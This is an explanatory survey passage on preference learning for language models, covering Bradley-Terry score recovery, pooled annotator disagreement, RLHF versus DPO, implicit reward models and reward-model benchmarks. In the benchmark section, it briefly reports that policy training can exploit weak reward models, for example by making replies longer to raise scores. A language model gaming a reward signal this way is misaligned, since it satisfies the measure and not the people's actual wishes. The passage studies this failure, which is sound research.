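Most of the theory assumes that a true score exists. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. They define ω(y, y′) as the probability that y is the preferred reply when the dataset compares y with y′ for a given prompt. A score can reproduce these probabilities exactly if and only if there is a positive function h with

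ω(y, y′) / ω(y′, y) = h(y) / h(y′)

for every compared pair. The score is then ln h, plus any constant.

One way to satisfy this condition is to draw the preferred and the rejected reply independently, each from its own distribution. Suppose a good writer produces replies A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a bad writer produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the good writer's reply is always labeled as preferred, the score of each reply is the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, which gives 1.10 for A, 0 for B and −1.61 for C. A is preferred to B in 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 of all pairs, and B to A in 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so A wins 75% of the pairs that contain both, which equals σ(1.10).

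We can use this score to distinguish the two writers. If the good writer also writes longer replies, length will raise the score even if no one wants them.

Independence between the preferred and rejected replies is sufficient for a score to fit the data, but not necessary. When a person with Bradley-Terry preferences picks the better of two replies, the preferred and rejected replies aren't independent, yet a score still fits. Pukdee and colleagues warn about datasets in which someone produces the preferred reply by editing the rejected one. If the edited version always wins, no finite difference in score can match the data.

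Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, the usual training loss is proportional to the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the true and predicted answer probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often the dataset compares it. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the closest available Bradley-Terry model even when no score fits the preferences exactly, and which model is closest depends on the choice of comparisons.

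In a simulation with 16 items, the error relative to the closest Bradley-Terry score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 as the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, even though no score could fit the data exactly. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 points when a score could fit the data exactly.

### When the people disagree

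Pooling answers from people who disagree can produce data that no score fits, even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 60% of the people who judge three replies belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2, with these rewards:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (60%) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 (40%) | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

In the pooled data, A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 54% of the time, and C beats A 54% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no assignment of scores to A, B and C can reproduce them.

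If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are about −0.02 for A, 0.02 for B and 0 for C. The replies look almost equally good, although everyone has clear preferences among them. If the dataset compares only A with B and B with C, the fitted scores are 0.29 for A, 0.17 for B and 0 for C, so A moves from last place to first even though no one's preferences have changed.

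The model fits that smaller dataset perfectly, so checking the fit wouldn't reveal the disagreement. The model ranks A above B, even though B's average reward is twice as high. Group 2's strong preference for B has little extra influence, because someone who prefers B by 6 picks it 99.8% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who prefers it by 3.

If the learner knows which group gave each answer, it can treat the group as part of the prompt, and a score can then fit each group's answers exactly. But each group's score has its own free constant, and the comparisons don't determine how much weight each group's wishes should have.

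### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on a formula that links a policy to a reward. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula.

The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy π with the highest average reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model μ, which is usually the language model before this training. The best policy has the same exponential form as for the drawer-opening robot:

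π(y|x) = μ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. DPO uses the other term, called the implicit reward, as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts π to fit the answers.

Suppose β = 1 and the reference model writes reply A with probability 0.02 and reply B with probability 0.04. If training swaps these probabilities, the implicit rewards are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for A and −0.69 for B, and the model predicts that people prefer A to B 80% of the time.

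DPO doesn't recover the per-prompt constants. Its implicit reward omits β ln Z(x), so a positive value means only that training has made the reply more likely, and the reply may still be bad.

Nika and colleagues compared how far the policies learned by RLHF and DPO fall short of the best policy. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and that the policy depends in a similar way on d_P features. Apart from a term caused by the KL penalty, the shortfall after n comparisons is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. If β is of order √(d_P/n), DPO's shortfall is also of order √(d_P/n), so the method with fewer features to learn has the better bound. If no weighted sum of the features equals the true reward, RLHF also has an error that more data don't remove, while DPO can reduce its extra error by adjusting β.

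Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method gives the better policy with unlimited data:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the language model represent the best policy? | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Depends on the case |

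These differences can matter in practice because the reward model and the language model may differ greatly in size. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter language model.

If the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same rewards but not the true one, RLHF and DPO do equally well. In this case, online DPO, which collects comparisons of the current language model's replies, can beat both. This is consistent with the result of Pukdee and colleagues, because a model that can't fit every comparison fits the frequent ones best, and online DPO makes comparisons of the current language model's replies frequent.

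For limited data, Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits the small number of relevant features has an error of at most order √(k·ln d/n). The reward model's advantage doesn't last as n grows, because d/n shrinks faster. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, and ignoring constant factors, the two bounds are equal at about 14,500 comparisons.

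### New wording and new subjects

A language model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, because it gives every reply an implicit reward. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared these implicit reward models with explicit ones, which have an extra scoring layer. They trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss.

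In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred replies always expressed agreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original replies perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%.

Accuracy can fall as low as 2%, far worse than guessing, because of how implicit rewards change during training. When training raises the score of a preferred reply, an explicit model also tends to raise the scores of replies with similar internal representations, whatever their wording. An implicit model raises the score by making particular tokens more likely, which can make other tokens with the same meaning less likely. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token replies and fixed internal representations, an implicit model's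 accuracy stays at 50% on tokens absent from its training data.

They also tested six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data. The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
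| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models did poorly on new wording, but after training on chat they did better than explicit ones on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics, both kinds performed close to chance on chat and code.

Implicit models can recognise good replies without being able to write them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Implicit models recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but didn't produce any. This is evidence against one proposed explanation for the weakness of implicit models, which is that they have to learn to write good replies as well as recognise them.

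The choice of training comparisons also affects accuracy on new text. Pukdee and colleagues trained a scoring layer on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. They measured the margin, which is the typical gap between scores, and a generalised form of graph connectivity. Connectivity is low if two scoring functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons and still differ widely on the test replies.

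| Training dataset | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity gave the lowest accuracy, and they emphasize safety more than UltraFeedback does. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both good connectivity and large margins. Four datasets are weak evidence for this, and the test labels came from another reward model.

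### Do benchmark scores predict the results of training?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. How much this helps depends on what they do with the model.

The best evidence that benchmarks predict performance concerns best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N replies and the reward model picks one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to pick the one correct reply out of four. They then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 replies to each prompt in seven other tests. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on these tests was 0.87.

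The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, to train one language model with each of 17 reward models. The language model's average score on nine tests was 54.1 before this training. Suitable reward models all raised it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results were much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high.

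Two papers report weak correlations. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models recognise individual users' preferences.

| Source | Use of the reward model | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| *R-Align*, three benchmarks | RLHF | 0.22 to 0.38 |
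| *Personalized RewardBench* | Best-of-N | 0.26 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | PPO | 0.37 |

The low correlations are uncertain. On one of the three benchmarks in *R-Align*, all the reward models had accuracies between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that a correlation would be hard to detect. The correlations in *Personalized RewardBench* compare rankings, and all of them are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were ranked. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.37 is indistinguishable from zero. *R-Align* also reports correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 for its own measure, which is meant to filter out correct verdicts with faulty reasoning, but other groups would need to confirm this.

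Accuracy can mislead for several reasons. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks use a fixed set of replies, while training applies the reward model to whatever the current language model writes. This matters less for best-of-N, which only chooses among replies that the initial model produces. In the experiments of *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, three kinds of reward model did about equally well in best-of-N, but two of them soon led to worse replies in PPO.

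As in the robot tasks, optimisation can exploit a feature that the test hardly penalises. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores largely by making replies longer. Reply length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores two replies 1.00 and 1.01 has the same accuracy as one that scores them 0 and 1, but the smaller gap gives the learning algorithm a much weaker signal. Razin and colleagues cite proofs that low variance in the scores slows training. RewardBench 2 partly tests gap sizes with questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among right ones.

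Errors also differ in how much harm they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that accuracy measures that account for this predict training results better than ordinary accuracy does, but it describes robust evaluation of reward models as an open problem.

### Using the strength of a preference

A single answer provides little information about the size of a gap, and few datasets repeat the same question often enough to estimate it from frequencies. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses other signs of preference strength, such as response time. Faster answers often indicate larger gaps, as in the data that Xing studied. Because some people answer faster than others, the method compares response times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person.

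Suppose a person answers one question in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. Let s₁ and s₂ be the score gaps between the preferred and rejected replies in the fast and slow answers. ResponseRank chooses scores that make the following probability large:

[e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] · [e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)].

The first factor is large if s₁ is positive and larger than s₂. The second is the Bradley-Terry probability of the slow answer. With gaps of s₁ = 1.7 for the fast answer and s₂ = 0.5 for the slow one, the product is 0.42. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.17. If a group contains only one answer, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

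This gives the learner information about the relative sizes of gaps, even across prompts. The learner still can't determine the per-prompt constants, because each gap is between two replies to the same prompt.

Kaufmann and colleagues also propose measuring whether a model has learned the sizes of gaps by correlating the absolute values of the true and predicted gaps. Ignoring the signs means a model can't score well just by getting the order right. Computing this correlation exactly requires the true rewards, which are available only in simulations.

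In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so it came from the times themselves. Real response times also depend on how long the replies are and how carefully people read them, so the reduction in data could be smaller with human answers. Kaufmann and colleagues also report improvements for language models, where they used agreement between annotators as the sign of preference strength.
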